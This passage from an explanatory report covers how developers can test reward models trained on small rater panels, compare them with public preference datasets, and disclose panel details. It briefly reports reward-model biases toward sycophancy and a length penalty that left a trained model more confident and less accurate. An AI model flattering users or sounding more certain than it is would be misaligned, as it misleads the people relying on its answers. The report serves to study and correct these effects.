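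The panel should judge the same pairs. If the raters prefer the feature as strongly as the reward model rewards it, the model has learned their taste. If they are indifferent, the extra reward probably came from the starting model, or from something else that usually appears with the feature in the training data. Outside raters can then show whether the panel's taste is widely shared.

This check can find only features that somebody thought to test, and correcting one may make another worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the response with the unwanted feature was marked as the worse one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy and from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure.

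Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias can introduce another. They trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and added a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

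Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of existing responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or does harm, even if the developer knows the true reward of each response. This is because the optimised model writes different responses from those in the test set, and the reward model may score them differently. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out that the correction had moved the bias or done harm.

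They recommend examining responses optimised by either best-of-N or full training, starting from at least two language models. The developer should measure length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together, including any it didn't try to change. With a small panel, it makes sense to also measure any feature on which the raters are known to differ.

### Comparing the panel with a broad sample

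A developer who can't recruit a broad sample can use a public one, such as PRISM or Community Alignment. Both datasets show which ratings came from the same person, so the developer can calculate how often the panel's reward model predicts each person's choices. The developer can then average over people instead of ratings, so that those who rated more don't get more weight.

The result needs a baseline, because nobody's choices are fully predictable. Suppose the panel's model predicts 60 per cent of choices in the public dataset. The developer can train a second reward model from the same starting model on the same number of ratings from the public dataset, then test both models on ratings from people who contributed to neither model's training data. If the second model also scores about 60 per cent, the panel has done as well as a broad sample of that size. If it scores 66 per cent, the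 panel's preferences probably differ from the public's, and the results for each country and subject may show where.

Such a gap could arise partly for reasons other than whose values the model has learned. The public prompts may differ from those the product receives, and the responses come from older models. Participants in Community Alignment gave their own opinions, while a company's raters may have followed detailed instructions. Some PRISM participants also gave very different scores to identical exchanges, which lowers the accuracy any model can reach. A large gap may even be desirable if the target is a profession's standard. A good match is also limited evidence, because neither dataset is a random sample of one product's users.

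### Whether a larger pool brings a model closer to a group

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ghost Annotator* that if a comparison shows that the model fits some group badly, recruiting more raters from that group may not be enough on its own. They had four small Llama and Qwen models label posts and comments for harmful content, and looked at cases where a model chose a label that no human had chosen. They used these cases to build a profile of each model, which they compared with the profiles of people who had rated offensive messages.

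They then calculated what share of each demographic group was among the quarter of raters most similar to the model. If group made no difference, the share would be about 25 per cent in every group. Men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group in the pool, with 169 members, but they had the lowest share of the ten groups, at 21 to 22 per cent when the model's profile came from any of three other datasets. For women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, the share was 28 to 29 per cent.

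The study is a useful warning against judging representation by headcount, but it doesn't test whether recruiting more raters helps, because the researchers used existing models that were not trained on this pool. Lai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the mismatch comes from the pretraining text. That would fit the findings of Christian and colleagues.

The mismatch is also uncertain. In a random group of 169 people, a share of 25 per cent would typically vary by about 3.3 points, so 21 or 22 per cent could be due to chance. Seeing the pattern in several models adds little evidence, because every comparison uses the same 169 people. Two models from different companies produced identical figures for all ten groups, which suggests that the measure depends more on differences among the raters than on the models. When the profiles came from the same dataset as the raters, the pattern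 did not hold, and the group's share ranged from 13 to 27 per cent.

A better test would be to train one reward model with 20 raters from the group and another with 200, keep the total number of ratings the same, and check both on members whose ratings were not used in training. Including more members would make the estimate of the group's average preference more precise. But if the group supplies only 5 per cent of all ratings, pooled training may still give its preferences little weight.

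### What to publish about the panel

Outsiders can't repeat most of these checks unless the developer describes its panel. The ten questions in the review by Chalkidis include who chose the model's objectives, which of them takes priority in a conflict, how the company selected prompts, and whether it filtered the ratings. The questions also cover the hiring, training and number of raters. For a small panel, a useful disclosure would go further and include:

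- the target, and who chose it
- the number of raters, how the company recruited and screened them, and the share of ratings that each one supplied
- the full instructions, with the date of each change
- the number of items, the ratings per item, and agreement before any discussion
- the rule for combining ratings, the starting model and β
- accuracy on each held-out rater, and any feature that depends heavily on one person
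- the subjects on which the panel and a broader sample disagree

Each rater's share of the ratings matters because five people on a panel of 40 may have supplied most of them. Anonymous codes are enough to show each person's share. If the company releases the ratings with these codes, outsiders can also retrain a model with one rater left out at a time.

In a panel of five, publishing a rater's age, nationality and profession could be enough to identify them. OpenAI avoided this by publishing only group totals from a voluntary, anonymous survey, but fewer than half of its raters responded. Demographic traits also predict individual judgements poorly, as the PluriHarms data showed. Instead of personal details, a company could publish how the panel voted on 50 public items that cover its most disputed subjects, such as when a chatbot should send someone to a doctor. Customers could then rate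 the same items and see where they disagree with the panel.
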